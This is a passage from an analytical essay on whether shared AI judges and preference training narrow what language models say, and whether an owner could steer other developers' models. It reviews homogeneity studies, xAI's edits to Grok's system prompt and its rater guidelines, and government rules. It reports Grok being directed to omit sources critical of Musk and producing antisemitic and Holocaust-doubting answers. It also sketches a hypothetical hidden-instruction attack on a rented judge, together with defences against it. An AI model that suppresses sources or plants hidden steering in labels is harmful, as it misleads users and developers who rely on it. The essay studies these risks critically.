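A judge shared by both developers would tend to produce the outcome in the second row, while separate in-house judges could produce the one in the third. In both cases, someone who uses only one model gets less variety, but in the third, someone who consults both models still gets two ideas. Only the second row fits the fourth condition, so a study that samples one model repeatedly can't test that condition.

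Variety of wording also differs from variety of claims. Two models can both name Ramaphosa as South Africa's president in sentences with almost no words in common. Changing the name to Zuma in either sentence would make the claim false but leave the wording almost identical.

### The "Artificial Hivemind"

The best-known evidence for convergence is Jiang, Chai and colleagues' *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). They collected 26,070 open-ended queries that people had sent to a chatbot, such as requests for a slogan or a story, and chose 100 for testing. More than 70 models each answered every query 50 times, with sampling settings that allow considerable randomness.

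The study compared answers using an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two lists. It is 1 when the lists point the same way and close to 0 when they have nothing in common.

When one model answered the same query several times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from two different models averaged 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 0.81. When asked to describe a line of phone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and shared other phrases. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen produced the same motto word for word.

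Jiang and colleagues also pooled 25 models' answers to each query and picked out the 50 that were most alike. These came from about 8 models on average. If each model's answers had been clearly distinct from the other models' answers, all 50 would have come from one model.

They do not settle on a cause. The possibilities they list include pretraining data, post-training, and contamination with text generated by other models.

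The researchers also collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 human preferences for each of 500 pairs, then compared them with scores from six reward models and four prompted judges, including GPT-4o. The scores tracked average human opinion much less closely on answers that people rated about equally and on those that raters disagreed about.

Part of that drop would occur even with a perfect judge, because the average ratings contain random error. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, an average of 25 has a random error of about 0.2 points. A perfect judge's scores would then correlate with the averages at 0.95 among answers whose true quality has a standard deviation of 0.6, but at only 0.71 among answers where that standard deviation is 0.2. Jiang and colleagues selected their subsets in several ways and got consistent results, but any selection of near-equal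 answers lowers the correlation in this way.

Their worry is still reasonable. Suppose people like two answers equally, the policy starts out equally likely to give either, and a reward model scores one of them 0.2 higher for no good reason. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy gives that answer 88 per cent of the time. A judge that scores equally good answers differently removes variety that human raters would have kept, and it favours the same answers for every developer who uses it.

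### How alike two different ideas look

A similarity score of 0.8 means little without a comparison. Jiang and colleagues report that answers to unrelated queries score 0.1 to 0.2, though they describe this range as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. Any two sensible answers to the same question will score higher than that, because they share a topic and much of their vocabulary.

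Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, built a stricter baseline from the original data. They took answers that 43 of the models had given to the same prompt and kept pairs that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They sorted the answers by idea in two ways, once by grouping their embeddings and once by having the model Claude Fable 5 read them. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72. A score of 0.7 between two models' answers therefore doesn't show that they express the same idea.

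Even among pairs that expressed different ideas, between 20 and 32 per cent scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61.2 per cent of all pairs from one model did so, under a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the share, so some of the repetition remains under the stricter test.

Schaeffer and colleagues also examined the study's most prominent example, the request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two groups of answers, one built on a river and a smaller one on a weaver. When Schaeffer's team had Claude label what each answer compared time to, the river appeared in 90.2 per cent of the original answers and weaving in 3.3 per cent. In a fresh sample from 15 newer models, the river appeared in 80.5 per cent. These results correct the earlier description, but the answers are still remarkably concentrated on one image.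 Answers about time were among the least varied of the twelve topics the team tried, so the example overstates the general pattern.

The same team points out that nobody knows how often people would choose the river, an image at least as old as Heraclitus. They ran a small pilot on a crowdsourcing site to find out, but abandoned the data because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

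### Content and form from 2024 to 2026

Two studies have tracked how similar models are over time. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) compared embeddings of answers from models released over three years. They used the hundred queries from *Artificial Hivemind* and a standard creativity test that asks for unusual uses of a familiar object. Answers became significantly less varied over time, which they read as a sign that models may be converging in creative substance.

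*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses 25 measures instead of one. Besides embeddings, these cover matches between individual sentences, overlap in wording, grammar, layout, emotional tone, and set phrases at the start and end of an answer. The study compares fifteen open models on 279 open-ended prompts, with one model from each of five families for each year from 2024 to 2026.

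Newer models repeated themselves more, but they mostly became less like one another. Distances between answers from the same model changed significantly on 22 measures and shrank on 17 of them. Distances between answers from different models changed significantly on 21 measures and grew on 14 of them.

| Measure | Change in distance between models, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole answer | −10.0% |
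| Matching of individual sentences | +9.6% |
| Overlap in wording (BLEU) | +1.2% |
| Whether the answer uses lists | −39.8% |
| Length | +31.5% |
| Richness of vocabulary | +78.0% |
| Closing phrases | +169.0% |

The first row matches the Patel team's result, so the conflict between the two studies is more about what to measure than about the data. To compare the measures, Qiu and colleagues asked people to rate how similar 90 pairs of answers were in meaning. The ratings correlated at 0.42 with whole-answer embeddings and 0.61 with sentence matching. The sample is small, but sentence matching also comes closer to measuring whether two models make the same points, and by that measure the models have drifted apart.

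Differences in length may account for some of the drift. As models differ more in how much they write, the longer answer will contain more sentences with no counterpart in the shorter one, even if the two agree on everything they both mention. None of the 25 measures checks whether two answers contradict each other, so an answer naming Ramaphosa and one naming Zuma could score as very similar.

Whole-answer embeddings have another weakness as a measure of convergence. For cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity, a little algebra gives

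distance between models = average distance within models + ½ |m_A − m_B|²

where m_A and m_B are the average embeddings of each model's answers. The last term is the part that reflects a real difference between the models. Across 18 current models, Qiu and colleagues found an average distance of 0.176 between models and 0.101 within them, which leaves only 0.075 for that term. If each model merely began to repeat itself more, the distance between models would fall as well, although their typical answers had come no closer together. Some of the convergence that researchers have reported between models may therefore be repetition within them.

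All fifteen models compared over time are open ones of modest size, and some families changed size between releases, so Qiu and colleagues call the trends descriptive. They warn that the largest commercial systems may behave differently, and some evidence suggests that they do.

### A baseline from people who were reading anyway

A human comparison exists for one task. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) used 2,523 sets of highlights that people had made in 120 web documents for their own purposes, on a platform where readers seldom see one another's marks. This avoids a problem with recruited participants, who may agree because they were given the same instructions.

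They asked 18 models from 11 companies to rank every sentence in each document by importance and kept the top fifth. Readers with more marks than that lost some at random, so that all sets had the same size. Early sentences attract everyone, so the researchers subtracted the overlap that position and length alone would produce:

excess agreement = (shared sentences − shared sentences expected by chance) / sentences chosen

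In a typical document of 70 sentences, each reader and each model picks 14. Two readers have 4.1 picks in common, compared with about 3.5 expected by chance. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 have 8.7 in common, compared with about 5.9 expected by chance. The chance figure is higher for the models because both favour similar positions in the document. As a share of the 14 picks, the overlap above chance is 0.04 for the readers and 0.20 for the models.

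That pair is an extreme case. The median across all 153 pairs of models was 0.093, a little over twice the human figure, and 28 pairs fell below the human figure. Two small models typically agreed at 0.041, about as much as two readers do. Median agreement was 0.178 among models from 2026 and 0.056 among those from 2024, but the newer set contains more large closed models, so the panel can't separate the effects of date and size. This rise looks like the opposite of Qiu's result, but the studies cover different models and tasks, and models can choose the same sentences as important and still write about them differently.

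The comparison is somewhat unfair to the readers. Cutting down a reader's marks at random discards some of the choices that reader cared about most, whereas each model submits its firmest choices. When Nakayashiki and Watanabe put GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 through the readers' procedure, agreement between the two models fell from 0.20 to 0.12, which halved the gap between models and readers. The models were also told to rank by importance, while the readers had no instruction. Telling a model to predict what a reader would mark instead changed its choices greatly, so the goal in the prompt explains some of the agreement between models, though the researchers couldn't say how much.

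Newer models also agreed more with readers, but none clearly agreed with readers more than readers agree with each other. Four models released after the analysis showed the same pattern. The study measures what models treat as important, and two models can select the same sentence even if only one of them treats it as true. Selection still matters, because users can't check a point that the model leaves out.

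### Which proposals disappear

None of these figures shows what goes missing. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) investigated this by comparing base models, which have only been pretrained, with the finished versions from the same eight open families. They asked for the best or most promising solution to the climate crisis in 64 phrasings, 50 times each, and sorted the replies into 48 topics.

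After post-training, the models mentioned renewable energy far more often, and social and political change or alternative economic systems less often. The researchers say renewable energy became almost 50 times more likely to appear in large models than in small base ones, but their estimate for large models, 44.7, is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. If a base model mentioned renewables in 20 per cent of its answers, its odds would be 0.25. Multiplying them by 44.7 gives odds of 11.2, or a probability of 92 per cent, so the topic would appear between four and five times as often.

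A second test, on poverty and homelessness, found a similar narrowing. Retraining workers and universal basic income became more common, while landlord reform and pension reform became less common. Peter and colleagues interpret the climate results as a preference for technical fixes over systemic change. Basic income fits that interpretation poorly, because it would be a very large change to the economy.

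On average, the eight families moved in a common direction, which matters for the fourth condition. The analysis lets each family start from its own level but estimates one shift for all of them, so a strong shift in some could hide a weak one in others. The team also tested fast, inexpensive models from four large developers, which followed most of the same pattern. Among the exceptions was nuclear power, which the open families mentioned less often after post-training but the commercial models mentioned much more often.

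The prompts encourage narrowing as well. Many of them ask for the single best approach in one sentence, and a model trained to follow instructions will give only its top answer, while a base model may ramble. Asking for ten approaches might well have recovered some of the missing topics. The comparison also treats everything after pretraining as one step, so it can't separate the effect of preference labels from that of training on example answers.

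### Variety lost at each stage of training

Ai2's OLMo 3 allows that separation because its developers released the model after every stage. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed three 7-billion-parameter versions. Think learned to reason at length before answering, Instruct answers directly, and RL-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. On 15 tasks, they sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured variety as the average distance between the answers' embeddings. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's variety.

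| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | No such stage | No such stage | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of variety came in its first stage of training, before any preference labels were used. In that stage it learned to imitate some 2.3 million worked answers from just two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct started from the Think model after that stage and trained on answers from a wider range of sources, including several of OpenAI's models, which restored part of the variety. Its DPO stage removed much of that variety again.

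Karouzos and colleagues think DPO did more to Instruct mainly because Instruct still had more to lose. Another possible reason is how the preference pairs were labelled. Think's pairs treated the larger model's answer as the better one, while a GPT model judged some of Instruct's. The two sets differed in other ways too, so the comparison can't show whether the judge made a difference.

The first stage matters for the argument about control because a developer can make a model far more uniform by training it to copy the answers of one or two others, with no judge involved. If several developers use the same teacher models, their own models could also grow alike, and the owners of the teacher models would have the influence.

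Evidence from a different chain of models seems to point to preference labels. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 200 TruthfulQA questions from Zephyr at each stage of its training. Zephyr learned from UltraFeedback, whose labels came from GPT-4. Liu grouped answers that shared many short sequences of text and counted the questions for which all ten answers fell into one group. The same test gave quite different results on Tülu 3, whose last training stage adds reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check.

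| Stage | Zephyr: one group only | Zephyr: average groups | Tülu 3: one group only | Tülu 3: average groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.0% | 9.28 | 0.0% | 9.46 |
| After SFT | 1.5% | 8.63 | 0.0% | 9.02 |
| After preference training | 4.0% | 8.01 | 0.5% | 9.31 |

The evidence for Liu's conclusion that DPO drives the collapse is thin. The rise from 1.5 to 4.0 per cent was from three questions to eight, out of 200. The average number of groups fell by about 0.6 at each stage, which suggests that imitation and preference training contributed equally. In Tülu 3, variety fell during SFT and then partly recovered, although GPT-4o had labelled its preference pairs. One company's models supplied the labels for both chains, and the outcome depended on the rest of the training recipe.

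Liu and Karouzos's team disagree partly because they measured variety differently. Liu grouped answers by shared wording, but Karouzos and colleagues found that wording often stayed as varied, or became more so, while meaning narrowed. Liu's own results show a similar gap. Answers from a version of Qwen3 all fell into one group on 40 per cent of the full set of 790 questions when grouped by shared wording, and on 79 per cent when grouped by embeddings, which represent meaning. Answer length also matters. In a test on 50 questions, the share with only one group fell from 32 per cent to 8 when Liu allowed answers of 200 tokens instead of 40. The models also had different starting points, and a model whose answers already narrowed during imitation training has little variety left for preference training to remove.

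Both of these studies sample one model at a time, so they belong in the first column of the river and thief table. Qiu and colleagues compared two models, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, after each training stage, so their results belong in the second column. The average embedding distance between the two was 0.252 after SFT, 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after the final reinforcement learning stage. Sentence matching and overlap in wording also showed the models becoming more similar, while differences in headings and in opening and closing phrases grew.

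This is the most direct evidence that preference training brings separate models closer together, but it covers only one pair of models from one developer. A shared judge probably doesn't explain all of the effect, because GPT-4o labelled Tülu 3's pairs, while a large part of OLMo 3's preference data used the size rule and no judge. The two recipes may have more in common in their prompts and in their developers' idea of a good answer. The formula for cosine distance also implies that the distance between the models would shrink if each model's answers became more repetitive.

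### Familiar text and the missing comparison

Human labels can narrow a model too. Slocum and colleagues traced the loss of diversity to training under the KL penalty, which exaggerates the majority's preferences whoever the raters are. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add a second mechanism they call typicality bias, which is people's tendency to prefer text that feels familiar over equally good text that doesn't. Liu reports that in Zhang's study a measure of diversity fell from 20.8 to 10.8 per cent after DPO.

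The formula for the optimal policy shows how a taste for the familiar would act. Suppose familiarity adds α times the logarithm of an answer's probability under the reference model to its reward. The optimum becomes

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r(y)/β)

where r(y) now stands for quality alone. With β at 0.1 and an invented α of 0.2, the exponent is 3. A reference model that prefers the river to the thief 60:40 would end up preferring it 77:23, although the raters think the two images equally good.

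If base models from different companies all favour the river because they learned from much the same text, each will come to favour it more strongly even when every company hires its own raters. The finished models would then resemble one another without a common judge. This would also help explain why variety declines under so many different training recipes.

To test whether machine labels make models more alike than human labels do, a researcher could have both people and an AI judge label the same answer pairs. The researcher would then train two copies of a base model from each of two developers, one on the human labels and one on the judge's. Measuring how much the two developers' models differ after training on each set of labels would show which set brings them closer. The stage-by-stage studies can't answer this because they compare checkpoints that developers had already released,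 which were trained on different data at every stage.

Lee et al. and Ivison et al. both compared human labels with machine labels, but neither measured how varied the answers were. Törnberg et al. found that copies of a model disagree less the more feedback they share, though all the feedback in their study simulated feedback from human users.

The evidence therefore supports only the first half of the fourth condition. In some respects, large recent models agree with each other more than people do, while smaller open models have grown apart in many features of their writing. Preference training probably contributes to the similarity among the large models. Shared pretraining text and shared teacher models are at least as plausible as causes, and the evidence doesn't show that machine labels in particular are responsible.

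### Correct answers and legitimate disagreement

Loss of variety is welcome when the lost answers were wrong. Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the loss was of this kind by measuring the distances between answers twice, first among all 16 and then among only the correct ones. If variety falls only in the first measure, training has removed only mistakes. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, less than 10 per cent of the loss remained among correct answers. The figure was 57 to 64 per cent on mathematics and 83 per cent on a test of following detailed instructions.

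Even useful narrowing has a drawback. The base model answered 56 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems correctly on one attempt, and taking the most common of 16 answers raised its score by 24 points. The Think model got 93 per cent on one attempt, and taking the most common of 16 answers added only 0.4 points, so its repeated answers had stopped working as a check on each other.

On TruthfulQA, voting lowered every model's score because the most common answer was often the misconception the question was written to test. In Liu's example from the same test, a model asked ten times what happens if you eat watermelon seeds answered each time, correctly, that they pass through the body. A model that always gave the same false answer would look just as consistent. When all ten answers agree, methods that detect errors by looking for disagreement among samples can do no better than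 chance. Asking a different company's model is a better test, to the extent that the two models don't share the mistake.

Questions of value have no correct answers to separate out. On PRISM, a collection of conversations about contested topics, the Think model lost 78 per cent of the base model's variety. A classifier still found many contradictions among its answers, so the model may have kept several positions while phrasing them alike, or it may have been inconsistent. The Instruct model's answers contradicted each other less, which Karouzos and colleagues interpret as a narrowing of the positions themselves. They caution that they can't tell from their measures which views were lost. To find out, a developer would have to list the positions people hold on a question and count how often the model still states each one.

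## Reported attempts to set what a model says is true, and the arguments about who holds that power

The fifth condition is that a judge's owner can deliberately use it to push other developers' models towards statements the owner chooses. The most detailed public cases of deliberate steering involve Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In nearly all of them, xAI was changing its own model, mainly through the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation.

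### Changes to Grok's instructions

Editing a system prompt can change a model's answers immediately, without training. Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025) and The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right* together describe five changes to Grok's prompt in 2025.

| Date | Reported instruction | What Grok then did | Explanation from xAI or Musk |
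|---|---|---|---|
| February | Ignore sources that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation | Left them out when users asked who spread the most | An employee made the change without approval |
| May | Give a specific response on a political topic | Brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and taxes | Someone modified the prompt without authorisation |
| Early July | Assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, and do not avoid politically incorrect claims | Praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks | Grok was too compliant with users |
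| 11 July | Do not blindly trust secondary sources such as mainstream media | Called the idea of many genders "subjective fluff", three days after describing genders as potentially infinite | None reported |
| 15 July | Return to an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers | Not reported | None reported |

Users discovered the February instruction by asking Grok to show its reasoning. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin blamed the change on a recent hire from OpenAI. He also said that Musk had no part in it. After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts and to prevent employees from changing them without review.

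Musk has intervened openly on other occasions. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, its answer was misinformation and disinformation. Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025), the answer then changed to low fertility rates, a favourite concern of his.

The New York Times measured the effect more systematically. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from the research organisation NORC, under the prompts that xAI had used at different times. By 11 July, more than half the answers had moved to the right, especially those on government and the economy. The Decoder's summary adds that Grok still leaned left on social issues, and the Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports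 that about a third of the answers had moved further left. Musk could therefore change many of Grok's answers within days, but the prompt gave him imprecise control.

Because the reporters recreated Grok's past behaviour by swapping prompts, their test shows what the prompts did and says little about training.

### Ratings from xAI's tutors

xAI also tried to influence Grok through ratings, but people gave them. Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke* describes a document that the company's raters, whom it calls tutors, were using in early 2025. It lists ten principles for rating answers, such as to be unbiased, to avoid moralising and not to follow popular narratives uncritically. It also marks sample answers as shining examples or as violations.

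One sample question asks whether it is possible to be racist against white people. Grok answered yes, then added, with a "however", that racism is often systemic and may affect marginalised groups differently. The document marks this as a violation because the qualification weakens what should have been a firm yes. Another sample answer lists what the US government is doing about the border crisis, and the document marks it down for leaving out the government's critics. Tutors learned to penalise a qualification in the first case and the lack of an opposing view in the second, both in the name of neutrality. A tutor who followed these examples would produce preference labels that look ordinary but consistently lean in one political direction.

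Of these cases, this one comes closest to steering through labels. But Business Insider doesn't explain how xAI used the ratings in training, and nobody measured their effect. Four workers thought the methods heavily favoured right-wing beliefs, while another with experience elsewhere called the work very normal.

In the Times test, the version of Grok that xAI sold to businesses, which lacked the public prompt, answered the same questions much more neutrally, much as ChatGPT or Gemini did. If the ratings had moved the underlying model far to the right, this version's answers should have leaned right too. The evidence is indirect, and 41 questions can't cover everything the tutors worked on, but it suggests that a few lines of instructions shifted Grok's answers more than months of rating did.

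In September 2025, xAI laid off about 500 workers, a third of its annotation team. According to The Week's *Elon Musk-led xAI fires around 500 Grok AI trainers* (2025), the company wanted fewer generalists and more specialists. The report gives no evidence that language models took over the ratings.

### From a rewritten corpus to Grokipedia

In June 2025 Musk announced that Grok would rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and that xAI would then retrain the model on the result. The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" with Grok* reports that he also asked users of X, his social network, to contribute "divisive facts" that were politically incorrect but true. Czopek found that the replies included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained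 deaths.

Rewriting the training corpus could change a model more than preference labels can, because it can add statements the model would never have generated and remove passages that contradict them. But none of these accounts shows that xAI rewrote the corpus before training Grok 4, which it released on 9 July, 18 days after Musk's request for facts, or before training any later model.

In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopaedia with about 885,000 articles written by a language model. It has since grown to more than 6 million. *What did Elon change?* (2025), an early comparison with Wikipedia, found that Grokipedia borrowed heavily from it, cited many more sources and had much looser standards for their quality. Some articles cited conversations with the Grok chatbot, so one Grok output was used as evidence for another.

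Grokipedia's political slant seems smaller than Musk's announcements suggest. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) describes an earlier study that found mostly left-leaning framings in both encyclopaedias, with Grokipedia modestly but consistently to the right of Wikipedia. Grokipedia's heavy borrowing from Wikipedia would help explain why the gap was not larger.

Grok also judged proposed changes to the articles. Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* found that Grok accepted about two thirds of its own suggestions and 70 per cent of those from people. This shows no obvious favouritism, although the two sets may have differed in quality. Grok's decisions resembled an AI judge's preference labels, but they changed an article rather than a model's weights.

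DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, found no decisions on suggested edits after late April 2026 and about 13,000 suggestions still waiting. The article text was also unchanged between archived copies of roughly 480 pages from before and after 24 April. They don't know whether xAI was preparing a major revision or had abandoned the project. Musk had meanwhile turned to another source of training text, telling employees of his rocket company SpaceX in August 2026 that Grok would learn from their internal data and work (Free Press Journal, *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work*, 2026).

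### Government rules in the United States and China

A government can influence many developers' models at once without owning them. In July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order on the language models that federal agencies buy. It requires these models to be truthful on factual questions, to prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, to acknowledge uncertainty, and to be ideologically neutral. Under the order, developers must not intentionally encode partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

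These two demands may conflict. Fulay and colleagues trained reward models only on facts, and the models leaned left. An agency could regard such a model as truthful or as partisan, depending on which test it used.

The order's word "intentionally" matters for machine labels because a developer that rents a judge model and unknowingly acquires its slant has not encoded that slant on purpose. The order also lets vendors show compliance by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations. Such disclosure is well suited to catching an instruction like Grok's but may miss a bias spread over 300,000 labels. In guidance issued in December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to put the principles into contracts and to obtain basic documents such as a model card and an acceptable use policy, and allowed them to ask for more detail, including about training. Neither the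 order nor the guidance prescribes preference labels as a way to comply.

China's rules cover more of the training process. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China. They require content to uphold "core socialist values", prohibit several kinds of political content, and require providers to improve the accuracy and reliability of their models' output. Developers who label data must write clear labelling rules, train their labellers and check samples of the work. If a model produces illegal content, the provider must correct the problem, for example by training the model further.

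China regulates preference labelling by law, and a developer could use the labels to meet the state's content rules. But the rules don't show which labels changed which answers, or whether people or models gave the labels. Models from different companies can still be pushed towards the same statements without a common judge, because each company can use its own labellers to train towards a single target set by the state.

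### Power over other developers' models

The Grok cases show that an owner can change what its own model asserts, sometimes overnight. They show much less power over other developers' models, because the prompt changes affected the public chatbot, and a developer using the business version as a judge would have received the more neutral model.

A judge's owner could still try the same thing on a developer who rents the judge. Suppose the developer pays for labels on a disputed statement, and the owner adds a hidden instruction that moves the judge's preference for it from just below 50 per cent to just above. Training could amplify that small shift into a large change in how the developer's model answers, while the developer would see only slightly different labels. The developer could protect itself by periodically relabelling a fixed set of old answers to see whether the labels change,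 or by running an open judge whose weights nobody can change remotely. This attack is hypothetical, and no owner in the cases here used AI-generated preference labels to steer another company's model. In the closest public allegation, made by Anthropic against DeepSeek, the company using the judge had set the political aim itself.

Grokipedia has reached other companies' products through retrieval, the method by which many chatbots search the web while composing an answer and cite what they find. DiResta and Robertson cite an analysis that found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia across AI systems, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million, roughly 70 times as many. OpenAI and Google could exclude Grokipedia at any time, so xAI's influence here depends on its competitors' search systems. The citations also do not show that xAI wrote the encyclopaedia to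 influence those systems.

### Where control might be concentrating

Critics who see control over knowledge concentrating mostly focus on parts of model development other than preference labels. In *Epistemic Subordination*, Abiri and Towfigh (2026) start with pretraining, arguing that the internet over-represents English-speaking and Western writers, that training turns this imbalance into a default spread over billions of parameters, and that later fine-tuning changes a model's outputs but not its underlying knowledge. They point out that a minority school can choose its own library, but its community can't afford to build its own foundation model. They want the law to regulate how developers build models as well as what those models do.

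The training experiments support part of this claim, since preference labels barely changed what models could recall. But for a user who asks only one question, the answer the model gives matters more than others it could have given. Labels did change the opinions models gave, so a model's default answers are easier to shift than the essay implies. Abiri and Towfigh also list alignment methods among the things the law should cover, which would make little sense if those methods could only make superficial changes.

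Abiri and Towfigh's claim that generative AI offers no editorial decision to review doesn't fit Grok either. An instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk is as clear an editorial decision as any newspaper makes, and reporters could identify both its wording and the company responsible. But if they are right that a model's defaults come from the whole internet, models may share a slant that no owner chose, and the fifth condition fails even where the second and fourth hold.

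Klonick and DiResta (2026), in *Invisible Source Skew*, are concerned with decisions, invisible to users, about which sources an AI system consults, which ones stay up to date and which data a company buys. Their clearest example is the discussion site Reddit, whose share of ChatGPT's search citations averaged 3.83 per cent from mid-July to 7 August 2026. A week later it had fallen to 0.52 per cent, and nobody outside OpenAI knows why. An earlier drop, in September 2025, roughly coincided with a technical change to Google's search results, although other analysts thought the change alone couldn't explain it. If the change did contribute, Google altered the sources behind a competitor's answers, apparently without meaning to.

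That would be more direct influence over another developer's product than any label had in the Grok cases. However, a citation count doesn't show whether the answers changed. ChatGPT might have made the same claims from different sources, and an answer based on fewer Reddit posts could be more or less accurate.

Klonick and DiResta's third example is Google's $10 million bid for the internal records of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines, which include about 100 million emails. They object that a bankruptcy court can give one developer exclusive access to rare evidence without anyone asking whether it is representative. They don't claim that Google will treat one failed airline as a model for all businesses.

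Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, give an economic reason to expect centralisation. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy, because too much of the necessary knowledge is local and hard to pass on. They argue that AI weakens this objection because it makes such knowledge easier to record and transfer, and lets a headquarters process more of it.

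Their model compares a headquarters with local managers, such as those of a café chain. Let λ be the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more productive when headquarters directs the assets together, and α the share of its value that the manager could realise alone. With N managers, and a headquarters able to process information about K of their businesses, central ownership is certain to be more efficient if

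λ > (N/K) · (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With ten cafés and an α of 0.1, λ must exceed about 2.24 to justify central control if headquarters can keep track of only five of them. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all ten, the threshold falls to about 1.12, so a modest gain from coordination is enough. This assumes that local knowledge can be moved to headquarters. When it can't, in the model, it is better to leave ownership with the managers.

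Brynjolfsson and Hitzig don't discuss preference labels, but labelling fits their first mechanism. Developers used to have to ask a doctor which answer was better. Once a judge model has learned to reproduce the doctor's judgment, a developer can apply it to a million answers from one office. Their economic model predicts central control within a firm, but it doesn't imply that one firm's judge will train everyone else's models. They note that the same logic can also decentralize control when headquarters' own knowledge becomes transferable. An open judge such as Llama 3.1 405B is an example, because a small developer can download it and use it to make its own decisions.

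They also describe limits to centralisation, including rare cases that training data seldom covers, unusual personal preferences, and laws that keep people in charge. Politically, they worry that economically dominant firms may also come to control access to information through search, summaries and the selection of content. They argue that whether this is a problem depends more on how accountable the firms are than on centralisation itself.

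### Human raters, written principles and rival models

Going back to human raters would not remove this power, since a company that wants slanted labels can evidently ask people for them. xAI instructed its tutors much as OpenAI had instructed InstructGPT's contractors. One worker told Business Insider that the training process appeared designed to filter out people with left-leaning beliefs.

Human raters make secrecy harder. Business Insider learned about the tutors' instructions from internal documents and seven current and former employees. With a judge model, far fewer people would need to know about a slanted instruction, and the model would apply it to every comparison with no raters to object. The same firm would hold the power either way, but outsiders would be less likely to hear about the instruction.

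The objection that RLHF exaggerates the majority's view also applies no matter who or what provides the labels. Abiri and Towfigh point to work on models that represent the full range of human values instead of only the majority's, and to a design in which one model consults smaller models trained for particular communities. Both ideas suit questions of value better than questions of fact, because a model that reproduced the full range of opinion on whether second-hand smoke exists, for example, would sometimes say it doesn't.

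Bai and colleagues argued for Constitutional AI on the grounds that written principles make a developer's choices open to challenge. The Grok cases give this some support. xAI published its prompts after May, so reporters could read the instruction about politically incorrect claims within days and link it to what Grok posted. But The Decoder observes that xAI can still change Grok's behaviour on its servers, so a published prompt can't rule out other interventions.

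A short principle may also reveal very little. "Be unbiased" is on the tutors' list, and hardly anyone would object to it, but the marked examples determined what it meant in practice. Gaebler and colleagues similarly found that three judges derived different rewards from one constitution. To contest a principle, people need to see how the developer applies it and have some means of changing it, and the text alone provides neither.

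Competition between developers gives users alternatives. Otto Kässi, a former Oxford researcher, told Business Insider that he saw Grok's training as a way to distinguish it from every other chatbot, and that there seemed to be an audience for it. Feedback from politically sorted users could also make models differ more, as it did in simulations by Törnberg and colleagues. Both would be evidence against a single company controlling what all models say.

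The neutral answers from the business version of Grok suggest that this variety can be shallow. xAI appears to have built a distinctive product in 2025 largely by adding instructions to a model that otherwise answered much like its rivals. Competition also doesn't reduce each owner's power over its own model. A Grok user who never consults another chatbot doesn't benefit if ChatGPT would have answered differently.

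An accurate shared labeller could still be better than this kind of variety. Czopek documents answers from Grok in May 2025 that cast doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. They added to the range of answers available from chatbots, but they were false. If every developer used an accurate labeller, it would give such answers a low score everywhere, which seems a clear gain on settled facts with good evidence.

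Sources also have to be updated to stay accurate. As of August 2026, Grokipedia still did not mention SpaceX's stock market launch in June, although several users had submitted the correction. OpenAI and Google can stop citing an outdated article at any time, but models trained on an outdated judge's labels would keep what they had learned until their developers retrained them.

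## Trials of ways to reduce dependence on one labeller

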